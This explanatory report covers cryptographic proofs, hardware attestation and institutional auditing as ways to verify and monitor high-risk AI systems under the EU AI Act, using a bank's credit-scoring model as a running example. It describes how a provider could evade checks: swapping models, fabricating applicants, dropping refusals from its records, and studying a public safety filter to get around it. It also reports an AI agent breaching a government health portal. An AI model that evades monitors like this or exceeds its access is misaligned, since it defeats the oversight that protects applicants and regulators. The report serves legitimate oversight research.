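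Proving one score in a thousand would also give the bank's supervisor little protection. The bank would produce 20 proofs a month, and if 1% of the scores were false, 20 random checks would find at least one false score only 18% of the time. To produce 300 proofs a month, the bank would have to prove one score in 67, which would take its workstation about three minutes.

### What each system proves

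Proofs about AI systems differ in which part of the process they cover, and a bank can't substitute one for another. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe ZKAudit, Arc and IMMACULATE:

| System | What it proves | What the bank's supervisor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | A company trained a hidden model on data it committed to, and the data or model passes a stated test | Whether the training data included a prohibited source |
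| Arc | A later audit concerns the same data and model as the original computation | Whether the bank gave the auditor different data |
| ZKMLOps | A committed model gives a stated score for an approved input | Whether the declared model produced a disputed test score |
| IMMACULATE | A service computed a random sample of its answers correctly | Whether the provider replaced the model with a cheaper one |
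| FairProof | A neural network treats people similar to a given applicant alike | Whether one applicant's result would change for a similar person |
| OATH | The approval gap over live decisions is below a limit | Whether the system favoured one group last year |

The systems also differ in how certain their results are. IMMACULATE gives a statistical guarantee for the service as a whole, because it proves only a sample of the answers. Arc avoids the computation a full zero-knowledge proof requires, but its receipts get longer as the auditor demands more certainty.

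### From a committed model to the running service

A proof about a committed model lets the supervisor be sure of what that model does, but it doesn't prevent a different model from being deployed. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and say that closing it requires other evidence, such as a hash chain of every answer given to users or attestation by trusted hardware.

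OATH largely closes this gap because it tests the decisions that applicants received. The table compares it with a proof that covers only a committed model and a set of test applications:

| What the bank might do | Proof about the model alone | OATH |
|---|---|---|
| Choose unusually easy test applications | Not detected | Detected if the gap on live decisions exceeds the limit |
| Use another model for real applicants | Not detected | Detected if the sample includes one of the changed answers |
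| Leave refusals out of its records | Not detected | Detected if the applicants sent their hashes |
| Invent applicants who get approved | Not detected | Not detected |
| Let loan officers overrule the model | Not detected | Not detected if the hash covers only the model's answer |

OATH's protection depends heavily on the software that sends the hashes. If this software runs in the bank's own web page, the bank could stop the page from sending hashes for people it plans to leave out. An app from the supervisor or a consumer group would be safer, but each applicant would have to install it.

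Invented applicants are a more serious problem. Suppose the bank receives 120,000 applications a year from each group and approves 60% of A and 50% of B. If it adds about 13,300 fictitious members of B with high incomes and no debts, all of whom the model would approve, B's approval rate rises to 55% and the gap halves, yet every record passes every check. Franzese and colleagues assume that someone has already confirmed the applicants' identities and that the bank, the applicants and the auditor don't collude. A supervisor could test the first assumption by comparing the applicants with a national credit register.

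Loan officers who override the model create a different problem. An applicant might score 640 with a cut-off of 620 and still be refused because an officer thinks their job is insecure. The proof counts this person as approved if the recorded answer is the model's. If it is the officer's, the check against the model fails, because the bank can't rerun an officer's judgment as a computation. OATH therefore works best for fully automated decisions, but the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

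### Requirements that a proof can't cover

A zero-knowledge proof works only for requirements that someone can write as a computation, such as an approval gap of at most five percentage points. Duties to assess risks properly or to ensure that staff can oversee the system effectively don't qualify. The AI Act doesn't set the five-point limit, so someone also has to choose it.

Even a suitable requirement may need slight changes. ZKMLOps rounds a model's decimal numbers before producing a proof, which can introduce errors of up to one part in a thousand. For a score of 620, this is about 0.6 points, enough to change the decision for someone at the cut-off. An auditor would need to check that such errors are too small to matter.

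OATH covers group fairness for systems that turn a score into a yes-or-no decision. A bank can meet a group fairness requirement and still treat people unfairly. In an example from Rathi and colleagues, a bank approves applicants from two groups at equal rates, but chooses the most creditworthy applicants from one group and the least creditworthy from the other. Creditworthy applicants in the second group are refused, and many of those who get loans will default.

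Rathi and colleagues therefore added two tests that compare individuals. One requires the same decision for any two applicants whose details, apart from the protected attribute, are sufficiently similar. With 20,000 applicants, this means comparing about 200 million pairs. The system fails if a single pair violates the rule, and a bank with a fixed cut-off would almost certainly have two similar applicants on either side of it, with scores of 619 and 621, for example. The test would be more useful if it counted the pairs that fail.

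The other test changes only the protected attribute, such as an applicant's sex, and requires the decision to stay the same. The bank has to run each application twice, but it needs only 20,000 comparisons. This test conflicts with the separate cut-offs that the 2024 version of OATH allows. If women need a score of 600 and men need 620, changing the sex of an applicant with a score of 610 changes the decision. The test also misses indirect discrimination, for example through an applicant's postcode.

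Comparing approval rates between groups also requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants report their group truthfully, and rely on other safeguards, such as legal penalties for false loan applications, to ensure this. A bank that doesn't collect data on ethnicity can't prove anything about the approval gap between ethnic groups. If it guesses ethnicity from people's names, the proof covers the calculation but not the accuracy of the guesses.

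## Trusted hardware that attests which model is running

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for large language models, such as the one that reads the bank's scanned payslips. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is much faster. It is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. The hardware can also sign an attestation, which is a statement of which code and data it loaded. But everyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware.

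### How attestation works

Suppose the provider runs the credit-scoring system on a rented server, and the supervisor wants evidence that a score of 640 came from the approved version of the model:

1. The server starts the scoring program in an isolated part of its memory. The processor encrypts this memory with keys that the server's operator doesn't have.
2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. This hash is the *measurement*. The program then loads the model and hashes that too.
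3. The supervisor sends a new random number, so that the provider can't reply with an old attestation.
4. The program scores the application, then hashes the model's hash, the application, the score and the random number together. The hardware signs the result and the measurement with a private key that the operator can't extract.
5. The supervisor uses the hardware maker's certificate to check the signature. It compares the measurement with the one it expects, and recalculates the hash from step 4.

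The supervisor can compute the expected measurement itself if the provider publishes the program's source code. The model can stay secret, because the supervisor needs only a hash of it.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested checks of this kind. They altered a line of the program in ten trials, one byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks detected every change. But the measurement describes the program as it started, so it stays the same if someone later uses a flaw in the program to run other code.

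Large models need graphics processors (GPUs). Recent NVIDIA GPUs, starting with the H100, can join the protected area and supply their own attestation, which the supervisor checks along with the main processor's.

### From an audit to each answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link an audit to the answers users later receive.

The auditor and the supervisor first agree on a test program and a set of payslips with known incomes. If the model is too big for the enclave, the provider can compress it inside an enclave by storing its numbers less precisely. That enclave then attests that the compressed model came from the full one.

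For the audit, the provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a new enclave. The provider then sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single result, for example that the model read 97% of the incomes correctly. An attestation in a public log links this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the payslips.

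When the system goes into use, another enclave downloads the audit's attestation and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the hash does not match the attestation, the program stops. Otherwise, the bank sends an encrypted payslip and receives an answer, with an attestation that covers the model, the audit result, the payslip and the answer. The provider therefore cannot switch models for any answer that has a valid attestation. If an answer is wrong, the bank can show the regulator that an audited model produced it.

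The paper's pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and the tests but not the result. A real system must sign the result too, or someone could publish a score of 99% next to a genuine attestation for a model that scored 90%. The design also lets a provider have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one to users. The attestation shows that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of exam-style questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

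In a similar arrangement, the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind never saw their prompts or the responses. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud, so keeping the prompts secret depended on hardware that Google operated.

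### What each party has to trust

| Party | What it has to trust |
|---|---|
| Provider | The hardware hides the model from the auditor and the server's operator, and the audit result reveals little about it |
| Auditor | The hardware hides the test cases from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to pass them |
| Supervisor | The hardware maker's key signs only genuine attestations, and somebody competent has checked the published program |
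| Bank and applicants | The same as the supervisor, and also that the audit tested something that matters to them |

Attestation shows which model gave an answer largely without relying on the provider's word. It does rely on the hardware maker and, to some extent, on whoever runs the server. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon's cloud division both made the hardware and ran the server. That is acceptable if the software company only rents the server, but if Amazon sold the scoring system, it would be attesting to its own product. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the hardware maker and the operator are independent and don't collude.

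*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which extends attestation to the training and evaluation of large models, excludes attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the machine. A provider with its own server room could do that, so a supervisor should prefer servers in another company's data centre.

### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which they had compressed to four bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, which covered exam-style questions, summaries and toxic content:

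| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave. Adding the enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine at twice the price.

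The bank might be able to afford even this prototype. Writing a 50-token summary of a payslip would take about 27 seconds, and 20,000 summaries a month would cost $58. These figures exclude the time and cost of reading the payslips.

#### Measurements on protected GPUs

Later studies compared GPUs with their protected mode on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports on its successor, the H200, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested up to eight of the newer B200s.

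| Study | GPU | Loss of speed in protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% for a smaller model, 17.5% for a larger one |
| *EnclaveX* | H200 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed.

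Asad and Grunseid explain why the losses can vary so much. Calculations on the GPU run at nearly full speed, but every instruction from the main processor must pass through an encrypted channel, which raises the time per instruction from about 3 to 16 microseconds. In their test, one step of text generation needed about 181 instructions. Sending them one by one made each step 2.4 times as long, while bundling them made it only 4% longer. Both work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not measure how long start-up and attestation take.

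If the hourly price stayed the same, even a GPU that lost 63% of its speed would cost only about $0.32 per 100,000 tokens, up from $0.12. Protected GPUs would therefore remove most of the prototype's extra cost.

Availability is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that customers could not get attested answers through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock, two major services for using large models. If the software company built its payslip reader on either service, it could not give the bank an attestation of the model. It could instead rent a protected machine and run an open model there.

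Computing the credit score itself does not require a GPU. *Laminator* (2024) describes how an enclave can attest the accuracy and demographic parity gap of an ordinary classification model on a given test dataset.

### The right model can still give bad answers

An attestation identifies the model that produced a score, but it doesn't show that the model still works well. Suppose an auditor tests the scoring system in January 2028 and finds an approval gap of three percentage points. By June 2029 the bank's applicants have changed and the gap is ten points. The model's hash is the same as before, so every score still comes with a valid attestation and the 2028 audit result of three points. The attestations would also remain valid if the bank's web form started sending the model the wrong incomes.

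The supervisor could require the attestation to include the audit date and reject results more than six months old. This would limit how outdated a result could become, but new audits would still use test cases, which might differ from live applications.

The bank could avoid attestation for some decisions by making them outside the enclave, just as it could leave decisions out of a log. The supervisor therefore needs an independent count of applications and must treat a missing attestation as a failure.

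### Running the monitor inside the hardware

A monitor inside an enclave can measure how the system performs on live cases. The supervisor could approve a program that reads each month's applications and decisions, calculates the approval gap, and releases only the two approval rates. The attestation would show that the bank ran the approved calculation. The supervisor would get a current figure without seeing anyone's application or having to trust the bank's arithmetic.

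Google already runs a monitor of this kind for its Recorder app, which transcribes and summarises speech on Pixel phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Phones whose owners have agreed to take part encrypt some transcripts and upload them with a list of permitted processing steps. A program in an enclave holds the decryption keys and releases them only to those steps. A language model in another enclave sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings. Google receives only the total for each topic, with random noise that hides any one person's contribution. The same system can run a model that rates the accuracy of the app's summaries, which is closer to what a supervisor would want.

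Google publishes the code, and phones check that the key-holding program and the permitted steps appear in a public log. This setup protects users' privacy but does not guarantee correct measurements. Cheu and colleagues explain that the permitted steps specify the privacy rules but not the exact analysis of each transcript, because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on that analysis. A supervisor would have to specify the analysis too, or the bank could change how the monitor counts approvals. The system also accepts made-up uploads, so a bank using a similar one could still add fictitious applicants.

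Other monitors check individual actions or answers. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name, built for supervised testing before release. The prototype runs on an Intel processor and an H100. It blocks an AI agent's actions if they depart from a plan made in advance, and uses a language model to check whether disclosures of personal data comply with privacy law. In simulated tasks with three different agent models, it blocked all the unlawful disclosures for two models and 81.8% for the third, and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones. The checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the enclave's own overhead.

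Jin and colleagues' system attests that a published safety filter checked each answer, but it made responses 25% to 38% slower. They warn that proving the filter ran does not prove safety. One of the filters they used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study the public code to find ways around the filter.

### If the hardware is flawed

Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in trusted hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that an attestation also covers the firmware and the program's base software, so users can reject versions with known flaws. They can do this only after someone discovers the flaw. Earlier attestations from that version then become doubtful, and the supervisor may have to rerun old applications from the bank's logs to check their scores.

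Another option is to run the same audit on hardware from several makers, which makes the result harder to forge but increases the risk of a leak. Suppose there are three types of hardware, each with an independent 5% chance of having a serious flaw. If the supervisor requires all three attestations to agree, a forger can succeed only if all three types are flawed, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But the model and the test cases are now in three places, and the chance that at least one type could leak them is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Similar designs may also share flaws, which would make forgery more likely than this calculation suggests.

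Cryptographic proofs can reduce the dependence on hardware makers. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposed system for fair-lending checks at banks, notes that an enclave could do the same calculation as its zero-knowledge proofs, but that the examiner would then have to trust a hardware vendor. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs most suitable for audits on demand. The bank's supervisor could therefore accept attestations for everyday scores and require proofs for disputed decisions and a random sample of the rest. A provider that had used a hardware flaw to switch models would be unable to prove the altered scores in the sample. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* also combines the two methods. Cryptography ensures that Google can obtain only anonymous totals, and enclaves add another layer of protection.

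A proof can't make leaked data secret again, and proofs are not yet fast enough for the payslip reader.

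## Who finds failures: providers, auditors, authorities and the public

Proofs and attested hardware let an outsider check a company's figures without seeing its secrets, but someone still has to request the evidence, read it and act on it. EU law leaves most of this work to the company that sells the system. Assessment bodies, hired auditors, public authorities, journalists and applicants can also find failures. They differ in what they can see and how much they depend on the company they are checking.

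### Four questions about independence

An auditor from another firm may still depend heavily on the bank or its provider. One can judge how much by asking who chooses the auditor, who pays, who controls access to the system and its data, and who may publish the findings.

| Monitor | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who controls access? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider monitoring its own system | Provider | Provider | Provider, though the bank holds the outcomes | Provider |
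| Notified body | Provider, from a list of approved bodies | Provider | The AI Act, which makes the provider open its documents and data | The body reports certificate decisions to the authorities but must keep the provider's secrets |
| Hired auditor | Client | Client | Client | Usually the client |
| Market surveillance authority | The state | The state | The AI Act | The authority, within confidentiality rules |
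| Journalist or researcher | Nobody outside their own organisation | Employer or funder | Bank and provider, except for public records and test queries | Journalist or researcher |

An auditor's right to publish can matter as much as the fee. Suppose the bank hires an auditor, who finds that the approval gap has reached ten percentage points. If the contract gives the bank control over the report, the bank can withhold it and hire someone else next year. Even though the auditor did honest work, the applicants and the supervisor would not learn of the finding.

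An auditor who is allowed to publish can still have a reason to be lenient. New York's employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring tools, and an auditor who often finds problems may lose clients to one who rarely does. Good evidence on this incentive comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

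Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they checked then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a bank's oversight is adequate. But AI auditors who depend on their clients for repeat business face the same temptation.

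Notified bodies fall between hired auditors and authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that they must be independent of both the provider and the operator of the system they assess. They therefore can't own a share of the product, but they still compete for the provider's business. Unlike ordinary consultants, they need approval from a national notifying authority, which also supervises them, so a body that passes bad systems could lose its approval.

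Journalists and researchers are the most independent monitors in the table but usually have the worst access. ProPublica could analyse the COMPAS scores because it obtained them from a Florida sheriff's office through a public-records request, but it would have no comparable right to a private bank's loan files.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, someone has to check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. This is called a conformity assessment, and Article 43 sets out the routes:

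| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other listed uses, except biometrics | Provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission | Provider or notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if no such standards or specifications exist or the provider has not fully applied them | Notified body |
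| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws |

If a biometric system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The software company therefore assesses its own credit-scoring system. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and confirms that its development process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The company also decides whether its monitoring plan is good enough, even if the plan consists of one questionnaire a year.

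The assessment routes were less clear in the Commission's original proposal. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, read it as letting a provider of any listed system assess it alone only if the system fully complied and harmonised standards existed. They objected that this was circular, because the provider would have to know that its system complied before it could choose how to find out. Under the law in force, providers of credit-scoring systems don't face this problem, because self-assessment is their only route. For biometric systems, the choice depends on whether the provider has applied the standards, which it can establish beforehand.

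The clearer rule in Article 43 requires fewer outside checks than Mökander and colleagues expected. On their reading, the delay in writing standards would have forced the software company to use a notified body, but missing standards have this effect only for biometric systems.

They also warned that enforcement was less strict than it looked, because most providers would check themselves and the public would not see how. They suggested publishing the assessments, including providers' trade-offs, or having independent third parties audit providers' quality management systems without a fixed schedule. Lawmakers adopted neither idea for self-assessed systems. The Act does set up a mostly public EU register of listed high-risk systems, but providers enter a description and their declaration of conformity there, not their test results.

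Lawmakers also lowered the maximum fine for companies that give authorities misleading information. The 2021 proposal set it at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the final law reduced this to €7.5 million or 1%.

#### Why monitoring stays with the provider

Even when a notified body has certified a system, the provider carries out the monitoring afterwards. Under EU product law, the manufacturer generally remains responsible for the product, and the outside body checks the manufacturer. For AI systems that it certifies under the Act's own procedure, the notified body must periodically audit the provider to confirm that it still applies its quality management system, which includes post-market monitoring. Such an audit can reveal, for example, that a face-recognition company has stopped collecting the error rates it promised to collect. Mökander and colleagues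 criticised the proposal for not specifying how often these audits should happen, and the final law sets no interval either.

The researchers distinguish between audits of an organisation's reasons for using a system, audits of its code, and audits of its effects on people. In their view, the assessment before sale has elements of the first two, and post-market monitoring adds the third. For credit scoring, no outsider has to take part at either stage. For a certified biometric system, an outsider examines the design closely, but the provider still measures the system's effects on the people whose faces it scans.

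### Whether the authorities are ready

Market surveillance authorities have the strongest combination of independence and access of any outside monitor. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can inspect providers' documents and data and impose penalties, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. This oversight depends on the authority existing and having enough qualified staff.

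According to the Future of Life Institute, nine member states had designated both a market surveillance and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, while 12 had made some progress and six had designated neither. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a later Greek newspaper article from November based on reporting by Politico, lists 16 countries that had missed the deadline and still not finished. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had no authority, and the other ten had only a provisional decision awaiting formal approval. That leaves 11 of 27 member states with a final designation.

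Even these counts are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute lists Hungary as finished because a government decree had named its authorities. It also lists Denmark as finished, under a law in force since August 2025, but a year later the B.T. article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named its supervisor and that people had no way to complain. The sources may be counting different things, such as a national law, a formal notice to the Commission or an office that actually takes complaints, which is the only one of the three that would much help a rejected job applicant.

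The Commission can take late countries to court through an infringement procedure, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start one. The countries still have a year before the main high-risk duties begin in December 2027, but a new authority needs time to recruit and train staff.

#### Staff and money

According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, technology and permanent staff, but it sets no minimum number of staff. Before the 2025 deadline, Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* reported a warning that authorities would lack both money and people who could understand what companies told them.

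Germany's telecoms and energy regulator took over as market surveillance authority on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline, and also became the national contact and complaints point (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). PPC Land's *German digital association expresses concerns over AI Act implementation* reports that a draft of the German law planned for 129 posts by 2027. The digital association doubted that the regulator could fill them, because AI specialists are scarce.

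Suppose a thorough inspection of a system like the bank's takes three specialists two months, or six person-months of work. If all 129 people did nothing else, they could inspect about 258 systems a year. In practice, many of them would be answering complaints, advising companies and coordinating with other authorities, so most providers could expect to go years without an inspection.

The staff numbers reported from Brussels cover people who mainly supervise companies such as OpenAI, while national authorities remain responsible for the bank's credit score. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes the unit that evaluates general-purpose models. An Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, mentions 38 additional staff for the EU's AI Office.

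How well a country is prepared also depends on the sector. A bank normally answers to its financial supervisor, which already has inspectors and experience with credit models. An employer using a hiring tool in Austria has no market surveillance authority to answer to yet. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, which know their sectors but each need their own AI expertise. Cyprus gave it to a single body, which can concentrate its experts, but they have to learn about subjects as different as exam marking and lifts.

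All 27 countries have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights. But in a country without a market surveillance authority, an equality commission investigating a hiring tool would have nowhere to send its request for documents.

### What 480 incidents reveal about who finds failures

Few studies have examined who discovers failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. They selected these from 1,365 records by keeping those from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases with little bearing on the monitoring of deployed systems.

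Companies' internal monitoring had found 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456. The study then used automated text analysis to look for signs that the companies had followed the AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the EU's data-protection law. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act. In 57.5%, someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred.

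#### How far the 95% figure can go

The database contains failures that became public, so it seldom includes faults that companies found and fixed quietly, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how many of these are missing. If the database included every failure that outsiders found, but only one in 20 of those that companies found themselves, its 24 cases found by companies would represent 480, and companies would have found 51% of all failures instead of 5%.

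Outsiders discovered at least 456 failures that companies had missed or not disclosed, so internal monitoring was not enough in those cases.

The 77.1% figure has a similar weakness because it partly depends on what reporters chose to write about. A reporter covering a family wrongly refused a loan has little reason to mention the provider's monitoring plan, so a company could have monitored its system carefully and still be counted among those without evidence of monitoring.

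#### The contrast between 87.5% and 5.3%

In the study, 21 of the 24 incidents found internally (87.5%) were at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the 456 found by outsiders (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring is at least a strong indicator of compliance and may be the most useful single step a company can take.

The small number of internal cases is a lesser problem. For 21 out of 24, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 68% to 97%, and even the lower end is far above 5.3%. The researchers' significance test also shows that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

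The more serious problem is that the study used the way an incident was discovered as part of its test for compliance. Its coding scheme for Article 72 combined "detection method" with keywords about monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring counted towards compliance almost by definition. A high compliance rate among such incidents would therefore largely reflect the coding scheme rather than how well providers met their monitoring duties.

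The study's comparison under the NIST framework is less circular. In that comparison, 95.8% of internally found incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the others. That gap is much smaller, partly because withdrawing a system after harm also counted toward alignment. Some circularity remains because the measure still included evidence of monitoring.

The companies also could not have been breaking Article 72 in any practical sense, because lawmakers adopted the AI Act only in 2024 and its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The sample included many countries and was not limited to high-risk systems. "Non-compliant" here means that public reports contained no sign of a practice that was not yet legally required.

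Mumtaz and colleagues project that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if companies monitored their systems internally, though they warn that this is not a causal estimate. Both figures come from the same 24 cases and the same coding, so the projection isn't a useful forecast. A better study would start with a full list of a company's deployed systems, record which ones it monitored, and count the failures that providers, auditors, authorities and the public each found.

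### Why providers should monitor, and the objections

Providers have the best technical access. They know which version of the model is running and can test a suspected fault within minutes, whereas an outsider first has to negotiate for documents. Mökander and colleagues note that this lack of access to internal processes hampers external audits. But access depends partly on the law, which can give a supervisor or an approved auditor the right to see logs and run tests, as the AI Act does for authorities. In credit scoring, the provider also needs others to cooperate, because it lacks the repayment records.

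Speed is a stronger argument. Suppose a fault begins on a random day and any check would reveal it. A yearly audit finds it after six months on average, by which time the bank has processed another 120,000 applications. A monthly check finds it after about two weeks and 10,000 applications. No outside auditor could match that speed without a permanent connection to the bank's data.

Early detection helps the public only if the company acts on it or tells someone who can. In June 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These dates come from *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian technology publication Information Age.

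A delay like this can happen because a company notices a breach late or reports it late. A reporting deadline, such as the AI Act's 15 days for most serious incidents, addresses only late reporting. The case also shows a limit of outside monitoring, since the government apparently had not noticed the intrusion into its own portal.

The Commission also argued for self-assessment in 2021 on the grounds that providers were best placed to intervene early in development and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. This was a good reason not to require thousands of outside assessments at once, but it is a weaker reason to make self-assessment permanent. Auditors gain experience by auditing, and they have little opportunity to do so when few audits are compulsory. Expertise also doesn't protect a provider's staff from pressure, as the hurried approval of JPMorgan Chase's faulty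 risk model suggests.

### Why outsiders should monitor, and the objections

A provider that discovers a serious fault may have to report it, repair the system and compensate customers. Suppose this would cost the software company €2 million, while concealing the fault would cost it €10 million in total if someone else found out. A company that cared only about money would conceal the fault whenever the chance of discovery was below 20%. Outside checks that raised this chance from 10% to 30% would make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Most companies also have a reputation to protect and staff with a conscience, but the example shows why outside checks matter even if insiders find most faults first.

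Outside monitoring also makes good results more credible. A consumer group would trust an approval gap measured by an auditor the supervisor chose more than one measured by the software company, even if both figures were correct.

Compulsory audits can become a formality. If the law doesn't say what auditors must measure, they may check that documents exist without ever calculating an approval gap. Mökander and colleagues warn that requirements nobody can put into practice encourage such box-ticking, and call for verifiable criteria. Even clear criteria can be incomplete. New York's criteria allowed auditors to compare scores above the median and ignore who got an interview.

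Another objection is that hired auditors are outsiders only in a limited sense. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, to undergo independent audits every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first US state law to do so. A credit-scoring provider in the EU, by contrast, can still choose never to invite an outsider in.

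But a legal duty to have an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent. If a developer can choose among competing firms, pay the one it picks and negotiate what that firm sees, the auditor has much the same incentives as the auditors Gujarat's factories hired. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring that auditors be assigned at random and paid from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Publishing the findings would help too, although a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers.

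Outsiders can also get help from people inside the company. The Commission has launched tools for filing complaints and for whistleblowers to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An engineer at the software company might notice that managers have removed the comparison between groups from the monthly report. The engineer has the provider's access without sharing all of its interests, and may find in a day what would take an auditor weeks. But whistleblowers risk their careers and can report only what they happen to see, so an authority can't plan its monitoring around them. A complaint about a credit score would still need a national authority with the staff to investigate it.

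## Systems that change, combine or act on their own

The bank's credit score is relatively easy to monitor because one fixed model gives each applicant a number, which the bank can later compare with the borrower's repayments. Other high-risk systems change every month, depend on another company's model, write text or control a robot.

One barrier Rao and colleagues list is that monitoring is largely specific to each use, since default rates can help assess a credit-scoring system but not one that reads scans. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that metrics are calculated differently for different uses, which made it hard to build a shared monitoring platform.

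Participants also asked repeatedly for common standards. Without them, companies can choose metrics that make their systems look good. If 5% of borrowers default, a provider can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy for a model that predicts that everyone will repay. But technical standards for AI can be out of date within a year, and companies that know which metric counts may improve only that one. A common framework could standardise what companies disclose, such as the metric they chose, its limit and how often they check it, and leave each sector to set its own metrics. A supervisor could then compare two credit-scoring systems, but still could not compare a credit-scoring system with one that reads scans.

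### Systems that change

Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system already on the market is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's product requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites EU product guidance under which the provider probably doesn't have to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

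Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the original assessment covered this |
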